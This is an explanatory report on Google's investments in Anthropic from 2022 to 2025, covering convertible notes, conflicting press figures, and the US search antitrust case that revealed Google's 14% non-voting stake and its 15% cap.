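# Google's Additional $1 Billion Investment in Anthropic

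## Google, Anthropic and the investments of 2023

The Financial Times reported on 22 January 2025 that Google was putting more than $1 billion of new money into Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. The Oman Observer's *Google to invest fresh $1 bln in OpenAI rival Anthropic, FT reports* (2025) states that the money was in addition to an existing $2 billion commitment. Google had by then owned part of Anthropic for about two years, and the earlier deals explain how it came to finance a competitor and why press accounts of the total disagree.

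### The two companies

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company. Two of the founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run it as chief executive and president. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the group left OpenAI after growing disillusioned with changes in its strategy and culture. One former OpenAI employee complained to Fortune that talk of safety there had often seemed a cover for business concerns.

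Anthropic's product, Claude, is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose or code. The company sells subscriptions to a Claude chatbot and charges other companies to connect their software to the models.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into its charter. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for Anthropic's stock market listing, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

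Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, had worldwide revenue of about £243 billion in 2023. It invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power, and offers Claude to business customers through Vertex AI, a Google service that gives access to models from several developers. It also competes with Anthropic, because its laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models, which do much the same work as Claude. The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), described these overlapping roles in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and counted Gemini and Claude among the leading models in the market. The rivalry intensified after the first investments, when Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, about a year after Anthropic first received money from Google.

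The cloud business, which rents out computers over the internet, is much of the reason for backing a competitor. A successful AI developer will need huge amounts of computing for years, and Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023) described investments like Google's as a way to secure the relationship early and steer the developer towards the investor's own cloud tools. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust and consumer protection agency, later read internal documents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the two developers they had backed. The staff's report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), says that one cloud company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a deal, and that at least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" towards building leading models itself. The report does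 not name these companies, so neither motive can safely be attributed to Google.

### Why the money has to come first

A language model's largest expense comes before it has any customers. To train the model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through specialised chips while software adjusts the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on text that FTC staff estimated was equal to about 112 million novels. Running the finished model for customers, which engineers call inference, requires additional chips.

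In April 2024, Dario Amodei said in an interview quoted by FTC staff that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the cost would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Silicon Republic's *Google reportedly pumps $1bn more into Anthropic* (2025) cited reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached about $1 billion for 2024. A year of sales at that rate would have paid for roughly one training run, leaving nothing for salaries, inference or the more expensive model due next.

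Developers also could not easily save money by using fewer chips. One of the cloud companies in the FTC study wrote that the quality of results across a broad range of AI tasks depended mostly on how much computing went into training. Most young companies could not afford to own the data centres they needed. Alphabet spent $13 billion on capital equipment in one quarter of 2024, about five times everything it had paid or promised to Anthropic by the end of 2023. Startups therefore rent computing, which requires either a lot of cash or an investor that owns data centres.

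By October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), although by then the business was bringing in more cash than it used and most of the money raised was still in the bank. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that the companies selling Anthropic its computing power were also lending it money and buying its shares. Google's deals of 2022 and 2023 were an early and much smaller version of this arrangement.

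### Stakes, valuations and convertible notes

A stake is the percentage of a company that an investor owns. When a company sells new shares in a funding round, their price implies a value for the whole company. The post-money valuation is the value before the new money is counted, called the pre-money valuation, plus the new money. An investor's new stake is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation.

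In a much later round, for example, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which means the pre-money valuation was $900 billion. The new investors together received 65/965 of the company, or about 6.7%. Existing shareholders who bought no more kept the same number of shares, but the total had grown, so a 10% stake would have shrunk to about 9.3%. This is called dilution, and it does no harm by itself if the new money makes the company worth more.

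A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares later, on terms the lender and borrower set in advance. It suits a young company whose value is hard to agree on, because the company gets the cash immediately and the two sides can put off setting a share price until the next funding round.

Suppose an investor makes an interest-free loan of $10 million to a startup whose founders hold all 7 million of its shares. A year later the startup sells 2 million new shares to other investors at $10 each. The loan converts at the same price, so the lender receives 1 million shares, or 10% of the 10 million now outstanding. At $10 a share, the post-money valuation is $100 million. The pre-money valuation is $70 million if the converted loan counts as new money.

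Two years later, the company is doing well and raises $100 million by selling another 2.5 million shares at $40 each. It now has 12.5 million shares and a post-money valuation of $500 million. The lender still has 1 million shares, which now make up 8% of the company instead of 10% and are worth $40 million instead of $10 million.

The stake a note produces can depend heavily on its terms, so it cannot be worked out from the note's size alone. Many notes give the lender a discount on the share price for investing early. With a 20% discount, the same $10 million would have converted at $8 a share into 1.25 million shares, and the lender's initial stake would have been about 12%.

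When a company that has issued convertible notes rises quickly in value, the shares it will owe its lenders also become more valuable, and it may have to record that increase as a loss. Anthropic's October 2026 filing reported a loss of about $80 billion for a period when its cash flow was positive, and Mowshowitz attributes the loss to this effect.

### The first $300 million

Google first invested in Anthropic at the end of 2022, when it provided $300 million, according to *What is Anthropic?* (Confino, 2023). The press did not report the investment until later. The CMA dates the earliest version of a side letter between the two companies to October 2022. The side letter, a private agreement, gave Google certain rights in addition to its shares.

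The companies announced the commercial side first, on 3 February 2023. Google Cloud (2023), Google's computing-rental business, said that Anthropic had chosen it as "preferred cloud provider". Google Cloud planned to build large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), which many AI developers use, and Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs for AI work, for Anthropic to train and run its models on. Customers cannot buy TPUs and have to rent time on them from Google, so a developer that adapts its software to TPUs also ties itself to some extent to Google's cloud. Anthropic, in its own announcement, described a partnership in which the companies would develop AI computing systems together.

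MediaPost's *Google Partners With AI Company Anthropic, Reportedly Makes Financial Investment* pointed out that Google's blog post on the partnership did not mention an investment. Google confirmed the $300 million to the Financial Times, which put the resulting stake at about 10%. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had to buy cloud computing from Google as a condition of the deal, according to the summary in Communications Today's *Google invests $300 million in artificial intelligence startup Anthropic*. Some of the money would therefore return to Google. The Financial Times compared the deal with Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI a few years earlier, which it called a "cash-for-computing investment".

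The reported figures are not quite consistent. If $300 million bought 10% of Anthropic in new shares, the company was worth $3 billion after the investment. But Mollman, citing the New York Times, wrote that the deal could value Anthropic at roughly $5 billion, in which case $300 million would buy only 6%. The higher figure may come from a different, slightly later transaction, since Bloomberg, citing the data company PitchBook, also gave a valuation of about $5 billion for early 2023. The CMA saw the exact terms but removed them from its published decision, so the 10% is best read as the Financial Times's approximation.

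Google was cautious compared with its rivals. Anthropic had already raised more than $700 million from others, and Microsoft was about to put $10 billion more into OpenAI. Google's shares also gave it no votes and no seat on Anthropic's board. Anthropic was still hardly a business. It had begun a limited test of Claude only in January 2023 and released the model to the public in March.

### The commitment of October 2023

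Google's next large step came about a month after Amazon, its competitor in cloud computing, agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and become its "primary cloud provider". According to Bloomberg's sources, Google had known over the summer that Anthropic was looking for money but had been reluctant to commit as much as Amazon did. Anthropic's decision to use Amazon's cloud still surprised some people inside Google. At the time, Anthropic ran mainly on its own servers and on machines rented from Google.

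On 27 October 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion in the company. Google had paid $500 million upfront and would add $1.5 billion over time, according to Reuters' *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2023). The spokesperson gave no public timetable for the remaining $1.5 billion.

The deal was a convertible note that would turn into shares at Anthropic's next funding round, as the company confirmed to Bloomberg. Anthropic had discussed a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion with investors, some of whom thought the price too high. An investment of $2 billion would have bought 40% of the company at the $5 billion valuation from earlier in the year, but only 10% at $20 billion and less than 7% at $30 billion. The note let Google invest before the price was settled. The companies did not publish the precise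 conversion terms or disclose a cap on Google's ownership, which became public only through an antitrust case against Google.

Before signing the note, Google had signed a separate multiyear cloud services contract with Anthropic. A person familiar with the details told Bloomberg that this contract was larger than the investment. The FTC staff, drawing on press reports, put Anthropic's spending commitment to Google at no less than $3 billion. If these accounts are right, Anthropic had promised to pay Google more for computing than Google had so far agreed to invest. Economists and journalists use the term "circular financing" for arrangements in which a supplier funds a customer that buys the supplier's products. The investment still had substance, because Google had to provide machines for the money and kept its claim to shares if Anthropic succeeded, but Google had less cash at risk than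 the headline figure.

Two weeks later the companies announced a wider partnership. Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) said that Anthropic would use Google's newest chip, the TPU v5e, for inference. Anthropic was already running one of the largest clusters in the industry on Google's system for managing software across many machines, and it used other Google products to store transaction records and analyse data. Moving all of that to another supplier would have taken work, whatever the contracts allowed. The CMA nevertheless found in 2024 that neither the supply of computing nor the sale of Claude through Google was exclusive, and that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them.

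### Paid and promised

Bloomberg reported that the October commitment came on top of $550 million that Google had invested in Anthropic "earlier this year". That figure almost certainly includes the first $300 million, even though that money arrived in late 2022, because the FTC staff's total would otherwise be higher. If so, Google added about $250 million between the first investment and the October deal.

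| Money from Google | Amount | Position at the end of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First investment, late 2022 | about $300 million | paid |
| Further investment before October 2023 | about $250 million (inferred) | paid |
| First part of the October 2023 commitment | $500 million | paid |
| Rest of the October 2023 commitment | $1.5 billion | promised |
| Total | about $2.55 billion | about $1.05 billion paid |

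Google had thus paid about two-fifths of the total attributed to it. Later accounts often failed to distinguish money paid from money promised. The FTC staff list $2.55 billion as the "investment amount" in their table of public reports, although that sum includes the $1.5 billion Google had promised for later. In January 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly invests $1B+ in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2025) described $2 billion as money Google had "already provided", while the Oman Observer called the same $2 billion a commitment.

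Waters (2025), in *Google to Invest $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic*, added the new $1 billion to these mixed figures and put the total at around $3 billion. Silicon Republic put it at more than $3 billion. Both totals start from the $2 billion of October 2023 and appear to leave out the earlier $550 million. With that included, Google's payments and promises together would have passed $3.5 billion. These totals don't show how much Anthropic had received by then. The CMA had the figures up to 2024 but redacted the amounts in its public decision.

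Waters also put Google's stake at 10%, the same percentage the Financial Times had reported for the first $300 million two years earlier. The stake may have stayed at 10% because new purchases offset dilution, or Waters may have repeated the old figure. Even an accurate percentage could leave out part of what Google had paid for, because a convertible note adds nothing to a stake until it converts.

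## The $1 billion reported in January 2025

The Financial Times first reported Google's new investment on 22 January 2025, and other news organisations followed the same day. Some later accounts put the deal in March 2025, probably because Anthropic closed a separate funding round that month and the press obtained court documents about Google's stake at about the same time. Neither company announced the investment, so the first reports relied on anonymous sources.

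### What the press reported

Four people with knowledge of the situation told the Financial Times that Google was increasing its stake in Anthropic with more than $1 billion of new money. Google and Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, whose article also ran in The Irish Times as *Google invests further $1bn in OpenAI rival Anthropic*. Meenaktshi's *Google to invest fresh $1 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic, FT reports* relied on the Financial Times for the investment, and added that Anthropic also declined to comment to Reuters and that Google did not immediately respond.

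CNBC and Bloomberg each had one source. CNBC's report, which NBC Miami carried, gave the same figure of more than $1 billion. Bloomberg's source said $1 billion, and Mint published the Bloomberg story the next day as *Google pours $1 bn in Anthropic* (2025). The technology news site TechCrunch reported "around" $1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic raises additional 1 bln USD from Google*.

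| Report | Amount | People cited | State of the deal | Google's earlier money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, in The Irish Times | more than $1 billion | four | Google "is making" the investment | about $2 billion committed |
| CNBC, on NBC Miami | more than $1 billion | one | Google "has agreed to" it | $2 billion invested |
| Bloomberg, in Mint | $1 billion | one | Google "is backing" Anthropic | more than $2 billion invested |
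| TechCrunch, via Xinhua | around $1 billion | not stated | Anthropic "has raised" it | about $2 billion (implied) |

The reports may have fewer independent sources than they appear to. CNBC's source also supplied Anthropic's December revenue and its growth over the year, and the Financial Times attributed the same two figures to a person with knowledge of the company's finances. The same person could well have spoken to both. Waters, writing a few days later, also cited a source familiar with the matter, but the article follows CNBC's so closely that it adds little. Most of the evidence comes from the Financial Times's four sources.

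### Anthropic's finances at the time

A group led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, was also close to investing $2 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of about $60 billion, three times the previous one. The Financial Times reported that Google's investment was separate from this deal. The Lightspeed round closed on 3 March 2025 at $3.5 billion, with a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The new investors received about 5.7% of the company.

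A valuation of $60 billion was about 60 times Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had reached $1 billion in December 2024, roughly ten times the level of a year earlier. That rate implies sales of about $83 million in December. If monthly sales had grown at a steady rate over the year, revenue for the whole of 2024 would have been only about $400 million, less than half of what Google was about to invest. Meenaktshi gave a lower figure for annualised revenue, about $875 million, but did not say which month it was for. Most of the revenue came from businesses, and investors did not expect Anthropic or its rivals to make a profit soon.

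Dario Amodei said at a Wall Street Journal event that week that Anthropic limited how much customers could use its models, partly because its computing systems were struggling to keep up with demand. SiliconANGLE suggested that Google's money could make it easier for Anthropic to buy more hardware.

Anthropic's competitors had more money. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had each raised more than $10 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's October funding round had valued it at up to $157 billion. On 21 January, the day before the Google story, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan for AI data centres across the United States. A news item published alongside Waters's article put its cost at $100 billion. Despite the timing, Google's investment was probably not a response to Stargate, because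 Google and Anthropic could hardly have negotiated it in a day.

### What the reports left out

None of the reports gave the price Google was paying, which determines how much of Anthropic it was buying. At a valuation of $60 billion, $1 billion buys about 1.7% of the company. At the previous valuation, which must have been about $20 billion if the new one was three times as high, it would have bought 5%. Court documents put Google's stake at 14% in March, compared with the 10% that CNBC had reported in January. The price can't be calculated from the difference, because the 10% may have been out of date and some of Google's older notes may have converted into shares in the meantime.

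The reports also did not make clear whether Google was buying shares or making another loan through a convertible note. Alphabet's accounts offer some clues, although they give totals for all of its investments and do not name Anthropic. Alphabet (2025) reported holding $2.9 billion of convertible notes at the end of 2024 and $423 million at the end of March 2025. During those three months it converted $3.0 billion of notes into shares. That sum included a gain of $416 million, so the notes had a recorded value of about $2.6 billion before they converted. Subtracting that from the 2024 total leaves about $300 million, only about $100 million less than Alphabet held at the end of March. Unless other borrowers repaid large loans in the same quarter, Alphabet cannot have lent Anthropic a new $1 billion between January and March.

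A purchase of shares fits the accounts better. The original cost of Alphabet's shares in private companies rose by about $3.7 billion during the quarter. If the converted notes account for $3.0 billion of that, the remaining $700 million or so is new purchases minus the original cost of any shares sold. Alphabet sold shares that had originally cost about $600 million, some of which may have been in private companies. A $1 billion purchase of Anthropic shares is therefore possible, but it would mean Alphabet bought few shares in other private companies that quarter.

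Google may also have paid at another time. The converted notes were worth more than the $2 billion that Google promised Anthropic in October 2023. This could be because they included loans to other companies, or because Google lent Anthropic extra money before the end of 2024 and reporters learned of it only in January. Google could also have paid after March, since CNBC wrote only that Google had agreed to invest.

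Later documents have not settled these questions. Fortune (2026) described Google's holding in June 2026 as "straight equity", unlike Amazon's mixture of preferred shares and convertible notes. But a convertible note bought in early 2025 could have converted into shares by then, so the description does not show what Google originally bought. Alphabet (2026), in its accounts to June 2026, referred to its main private investment only as "a private company" and gave one combined original cost for a large group of holdings.

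Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing for its stock market listing. They include financing agreements with Google, Amazon and the chip company Broadcom, but Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out several of the prices at which loans convert into shares. US securities rules allow this for details that a company treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. The Google money that Rijo describes is $30 billion tied to revenue targets, part of a commitment Google made in April 2026.

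It was also unclear how much of the $1 billion was new. Google's October 2023 commitment included $1.5 billion to be paid later, and someone who saw only the transfer could have mistaken a payment under that commitment for a new investment.

The best evidence on this point comes from Anthropic's filings in an antitrust case against Google. The New York Times' *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* (2025) reported in March that Google had invested more than $3 billion in total. Google was also due to lend Anthropic another $750 million in September 2025, under a convertible note the companies agreed to in 2023. The newspaper did not give a source for the $3 billion total, but Data Center Dynamics attributed it to the filings.

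By the end of October 2023, Google had paid or promised about $2.55 billion. Even if the New York Times counted promises as well as payments, Google had to add at least $450 million to pass $3 billion. At least part of the January investment must therefore have been in addition to the earlier commitments that the press knew about, unless Google made another investment in 2024 that never became public.

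The new investment was probably larger than $1 billion. If the $750 million due in September was the last part of the October 2023 commitment, Google had paid at most $1.8 billion of the older money by March. To have paid more than $3 billion in total, it would have needed to add at least $1.2 billion of new money, which is consistent with the Financial Times's figure of "more than $1 billion".

The public figures are also consistent with another explanation of the $1.2 billion. Google could have already paid the whole $2.55 billion, with the $750 million coming from a separate agreement in 2023. The Financial Times's sources could then have combined $450 million of new money with the $750 million still to come, in which case more than half of the total would have been committed in 2023.

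### Why Google invested

The Financial Times described the investment as part of Google's efforts to diversify its AI business and compete with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Google had invented the technology behind models such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4, but it had been slower to turn that technology into products. But Anthropic was too small to diversify Google's income. Alphabet had revenue of $90 billion in the first three months of 2025, or about $1 billion a day, which was as much as Anthropic was earning in a year. Google also had no votes it could use to steer Anthropic against Amazon, which had invested $8 billion and was Anthropic's main cloud supplier.

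The investment makes more sense as insurance against Google's own models falling behind. Chris Nicholson, an investor at the venture capital firm Page One Ventures, told The New York Times that Google had enough cash to "bet on multiple horses". Its parent company, Alphabet, held about $95 billion in cash and securities that it could easily sell. But if people had started asking Claude their questions instead of searching Google, the stake would have made up for only a small part of the loss. At a valuation of $60 billion, a 10% stake was worth $6 billion, while Google's search business brought in about $51 billion in a single quarter.

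This argument became more persuasive as Anthropic's value rose. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, wrote that Google would win if Gemini succeeded and would not lose if Claude did. By then investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Gruber put Google's share at a little over $50 billion. He also pointed out that OpenAI could beat both Google and Anthropic, and then the stake would be little help. That was a serious possibility in January 2025, when OpenAI was worth more than twice as much as Anthropic.

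Google gave a more ordinary explanation in March, when it told The New York Times that it invested in companies to make a return and to grow the market. Anthropic's revenue had just grown tenfold, so it was reasonable to hope for a return, although a price of 60 times revenue already assumed a lot more growth. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported that revenue then grew 12-fold in 2025. Google could not have known in January that growth would speed up. Anthropic also lost $42 billion that year, but $34 billion of this was an accounting charge.

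Growing the market could also mean more business for Google's cloud, which was competing with Amazon's for Anthropic's work. In November 2024, Amazon had agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic, and its cloud business had become Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner". Anthropic planned to train future models on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The two companies were also building a supercomputer with hundreds of thousands of these chips, which they expected to provide more than five times the computing power used to train Anthropic's best models at the time. If Anthropic moved most of its work to Amazon's chips, Google would lose a large customer for its TPUs.

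Yet nobody reported in January that Anthropic had promised to buy more cloud services from Google in return for the money. CNBC mentioned only the large cloud contract that the companies already had, and SiliconANGLE wrote that it was unclear whether Anthropic would use Google's cloud more. It is plausible that Google invested to gain cloud business, and this matches what FTC staff found in the internal documents of companies making similar deals, but there was no evidence of it for this investment at the time.

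Anthropic had its own reason to accept the money, which helped to balance Amazon's much larger investment. It told the court that it had worked to avoid being owned or dominated by a single technology giant.

The Financial Times also mentioned that Lina Khan, who had led the FTC's investigation into partnerships between large technology companies and AI startups, was about to leave, and that dealmakers were becoming more confident. This may have helped, but Google still faced a serious legal risk in adding to its stake in Anthropic. The Justice Department was asking a court to make Google sell AI businesses that could compete with its search engine, possibly including that stake, and did not drop the demand until March.

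The Lightspeed round is a simpler explanation for the timing. It was about to reduce Google's percentage stake, and it gave both sides a current price. The two deals together brought in about $4.5 billion. If Google paid the same price as Lightspeed, it needed to invest only $450 million to keep a 10% stake, less than half of what it put in.

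## The antitrust case that disclosed Google's terms

When the Financial Times reported Google's new $1 billion investment in January 2025, the US Justice Department had for two months been asking a federal court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic opposed the sale in court, and its filings revealed how much of the company Google owned and on what terms.

### The search monopoly case

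The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolisation. Another 38 states and territories filed a similar suit about two months later, and the court combined the two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google had contracts with Apple, other phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers that made its search engine the default on their products. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. He found that the contracts had kept rival search engines from reaching enough users to improve their results. The court had left the choice of remedies for a separate trial.

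Anthropic had no part in these contracts and did not yet exist when the government first sued. Tech Policy Press's *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* described AI as a "blip" in the first stage of the case and a major subject in the second.

### Why the government wanted Google to sell

On 20 November 2024, the government proposed remedies that would make Google sell the Chrome browser, stop paying other companies for search traffic and share data with rival search engines. It also asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments and to forbid new ones in any company that controlled "a search access point or an AI product", according to the law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025). PYMNTS's *DOJ Proposal in Antitrust Case Aims to Undo Google-Anthropic Partnership* cites a Bloomberg report from the next day that the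 government meant this to cover the stake in Anthropic. Google criticised the proposal as a whole but did not comment directly on Anthropic, according to Verdict's *US DoJ seeks to unwind Google-Anthropic partnership* (2024).

People can ask a chatbot many of the questions they would otherwise type into Google. In its case for a sale, the government therefore argued that AI companies might enter the markets Google had monopolised, and called them "reasonably anticipated competitive threats" to search engines. By investing in them, Google could gain influence over the businesses most likely to take its users.

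The government's stated concern was Google's influence over Anthropic, but owning part of a competitor can weaken competition even without influence. If Google owns 14% of Anthropic, it gets back 14 cents, through its share of Anthropic's profit, of every dollar of profit that Anthropic takes from Google's search business. Google would still lose the other 86 cents, so a stake of this size would only slightly reduce its incentive to compete.

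Judges in antitrust cases can order more than an end to the illegal conduct. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cites case law under which a remedy should free the market from the harm, end the monopoly, take away what the company gained by breaking the law, and leave no practices likely to create a new monopoly. The proposal to make Google sell its AI investments mainly served the last aim. The Justice Department wanted to stop Google from using AI to get around the other remedies and strengthen its hold on search.

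The demand had a weaker basis than the rest of the proposal because Mehta had found that Google's default contracts broke the law but had made no such finding about its AI investments. To order a sale, he would have had to accept a prediction about how Google might use its stakes in a fast-changing market. Google replied that the proposal would "chill" its investment in AI and hurt American technological leadership.

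The proposed judgment was not binding, so Google was free to put more money into Anthropic in January 2025. But if Mehta had adopted the proposal, Google would have had to sell the new holding along with the old one. It would probably have recovered some of the $1 billion, so its main risk was selling at a poor price and missing any later increase in value. Google also had some reason to expect changes to the proposal. At a hearing on 17 January, five days before the Financial Times published its story, Mehta had raised concerns that parts of the proposal lacked detail.

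### Anthropic's case against a forced sale

In February 2025, Anthropic asked Mehta for permission to submit sworn statements and a written argument. It warned that a "forced, expedited sale" could lower its market value and make it harder to raise money, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*. That could leave it unable to develop new products and keep up with competitors.

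The size of the stake makes this concern understandable. At Anthropic's March valuation of $61.5 billion, a 14% holding was worth about $8.6 billion, roughly two and a half times the amount raised in the whole Lightspeed round. Buyers would have known that Google had to sell, and could have waited for a discount. A low price for Google's shares would have made it harder for Anthropic to sell new shares at a higher one. The proceeds would also have gone to Google, so investors could have spent billions on Anthropic's shares without giving the company any money to train models.

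Anthropic also argued that a sale would harm competition, since weakening Anthropic would strengthen its much larger rivals. It reminded the court that Microsoft had invested almost $14 billion in OpenAI, as VideoWeek (2025) reported. Microsoft owns Bing, which competes with Google Search, but it was not a defendant and could have kept its investment whatever the court decided about Google.

These arguments were strongest against a quick sale. Investors were keen to buy Anthropic's shares at three times the previous valuation, so Google could probably have found buyers given a year or two. Anthropic also had reasons to defend Google, which supplied it with computing as well as money. But the argument about competition applied to a slow sale too. If the government wanted strong challengers to Google's search engine, it made little sense to take a well-funded investor away from one of them,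 unless that investor was likely to hold the challenger back.

In one of the sworn statements, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI startups, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. The government asked Mehta to reject the statement because it came too late. The government had raised the possibility of a forced split in October 2024, and Anthropic had waited until February to respond. MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle* reported that the government did not object to Anthropic filing a written argument as a "friend of the court", an outsider who offers relevant information.

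In early April, before the trial on remedies began, Mehta denied Anthropic's request to take part. The government had already dropped its demand for a sale by then.

### The terms Anthropic disclosed

The New York Times obtained Anthropic's filings and described them in March 2025. Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own at most 15%. It had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Google had invested more than $3 billion and was due to invest another $750 million through a note in September.

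Data Center Dynamics pointed out that Google's investments were well known but the size of its stake had been secret. The CMA had already reported in December 2024 that Google's shares carried no votes and that its loans would also convert into non-voting shares. Anthropic's filings disclosed the figures missing from the CMA's published decision, as well as the 15% cap.

Siegler, a technology writer, called 14% "quite a large stake" and compared it with the roughly 20% that a venture capital firm usually wants when it leads a funding round. Such a firm often also gets a board seat, so Google had accepted unusually few rights for its money.

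Google had also made a large profit on paper. VideoWeek described the holding as a "$3 billion stake", which was roughly what Google had paid for it. At the March valuation, Google's 14% of Anthropic was worth almost three times that.

The cap prevented Google from gradually buying control of Anthropic, but it did not set a dollar limit on Google's investment, so Google could invest more as Anthropic's value grew. A 15% stake is worth $9 billion at a company valuation of $60 billion and $90 billion at a valuation of $600 billion. Google could also buy more shares whenever Anthropic diluted its stake by selling stock to other investors.

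According to Thurrott, the two companies agreed on the cap in 2023, and the $750 million due in September would bring Google up to it. If the loan converted at the March price, it would have bought about 1.2% of Anthropic and, after allowing for the dilution of Google's older shares, brought Google's total almost exactly to the 15% cap. But if the conversion price rose with Anthropic's valuation, the loan would have bought a smaller percentage and could have left Google below the cap.

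### From a forced sale to a duty to give notice

The government dropped the demand on 7 March 2025, before The New York Times published the terms. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that Google could keep its existing stakes in companies such as Anthropic but would have to notify antitrust officials before investing in any more AI companies. The government still wanted Google to sell Chrome.

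The US Department of Justice attributed the change to evidence from discovery, the stage of a case in which each side obtains documents and testimony. The evidence suggested that banning Google from owning stakes in AI companies could have "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department did not identify the evidence or say what the consequences might be. Its reasoning resembles Anthropic's argument from the month before, but Google had also argued on national security grounds that it should keep its AI investments.

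Politics may also have played a part. President Biden's administration made the original demand, and President Trump's withdrew it less than seven weeks after taking office. Mintz called this the first concrete sign that the two administrations differed on how closely the department should scrutinise AI. The government probably had less confidence in this demand than in the others, and the new administration was probably reluctant to restrict investment in AI. A general wish to go easy on Google is a less likely explanation, because the new administration kept the demand to sell Chrome, a much more important part of Google's business, and the 38 state attorneys general in the case also supported the revised proposal.

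The department remained worried that Google could use its "sizable capital" to influence AI companies. Under the revised proposal, Google would have had to notify the government before it invested in, collaborated with or acquired current or potential competitors in search and search advertising. This requirement would not have blocked a deal by itself, but it would have given officials time to examine and oppose one before it went ahead.

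Anthropic objected to this milder remedy as well. *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (Perlman, 2025) reports that the company still wanted to be heard in April because it was concerned about the notice requirement. A company negotiating with several investors might prefer one that could pay immediately over one that had to wait for officials to review the deal, so the requirement could have made Google's money less useful to Anthropic even if the government never opposed an investment.

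After the trial, the US Department of Justice (2025) answered this objection in its proposed findings by citing one of Google's own witnesses, an economist named Hitt. Hitt had testified that there seemed to be "a lot of money floating around in AI" and that data, skilled staff and computing power were available to Google's competitors. The department argued that if this was true, AI companies did not depend on Google's investments, and a duty to give notice would not burden them.

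This testimony undermined Anthropic's claim that losing Google as an investor would seriously damage it. It also weakened the government's concern, because a company that can easily raise money elsewhere has less reason to do what Google wants. The dispute depended on how easily Anthropic could replace Google, which could not be determined from the size of the investment.

### The 2025 judgment and the appeals

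Mehta announced the remedies on 2 September 2025. He refused to order a sale of Chrome and rejected a requirement that Google give notice of AI deals, which the Congressional Research Service calls an "investment reporting requirement". The government was no longer asking for Google to sell its AI investments, so the ruling did not decide that question.

ITIF's *Breakdown, Not Breakup* (2025) explains why Judge Mehta rejected the notice requirement. ITIF, a think tank that opposed breaking up Google, approved of this part of the decision. By its account, Mehta was fairly willing to accept measures that would undo the effects of Google's illegal contracts if they were a "reasonable method" of doing so, but he demanded more certainty before restricting other conduct to prevent a future monopoly. Showing that Google's investments "could" harm competition was not enough.

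This is a strict test for a reporting requirement, since officials would have used the notices to find out which investments were likely to cause harm. But the case the government had won was about default contracts for search. If a court could require reports on any activity that might become a problem, a company found liable for one practice could face supervision of almost its whole business.

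| Stage | Existing stakes in AI companies | New AI investments | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's proposal, November 2024 | Google must sell | banned | Google must sell |
| Revised proposal, March 2025 | Google keeps them | allowed after notice | Google must sell |
| Final judgment, December 2025 | Google keeps them | allowed with no special notice | Google keeps it |

Mehta signed the *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) on 5 December 2025. It took effect 60 days later and lasts six years, until February 2032, unless the court changes the term. Ordinary merger law still applied to Google's stakes in AI companies, but the judgment contains no order about them, so Google could make its much larger commitment to Anthropic in April 2026 without giving the notice the government had wanted.

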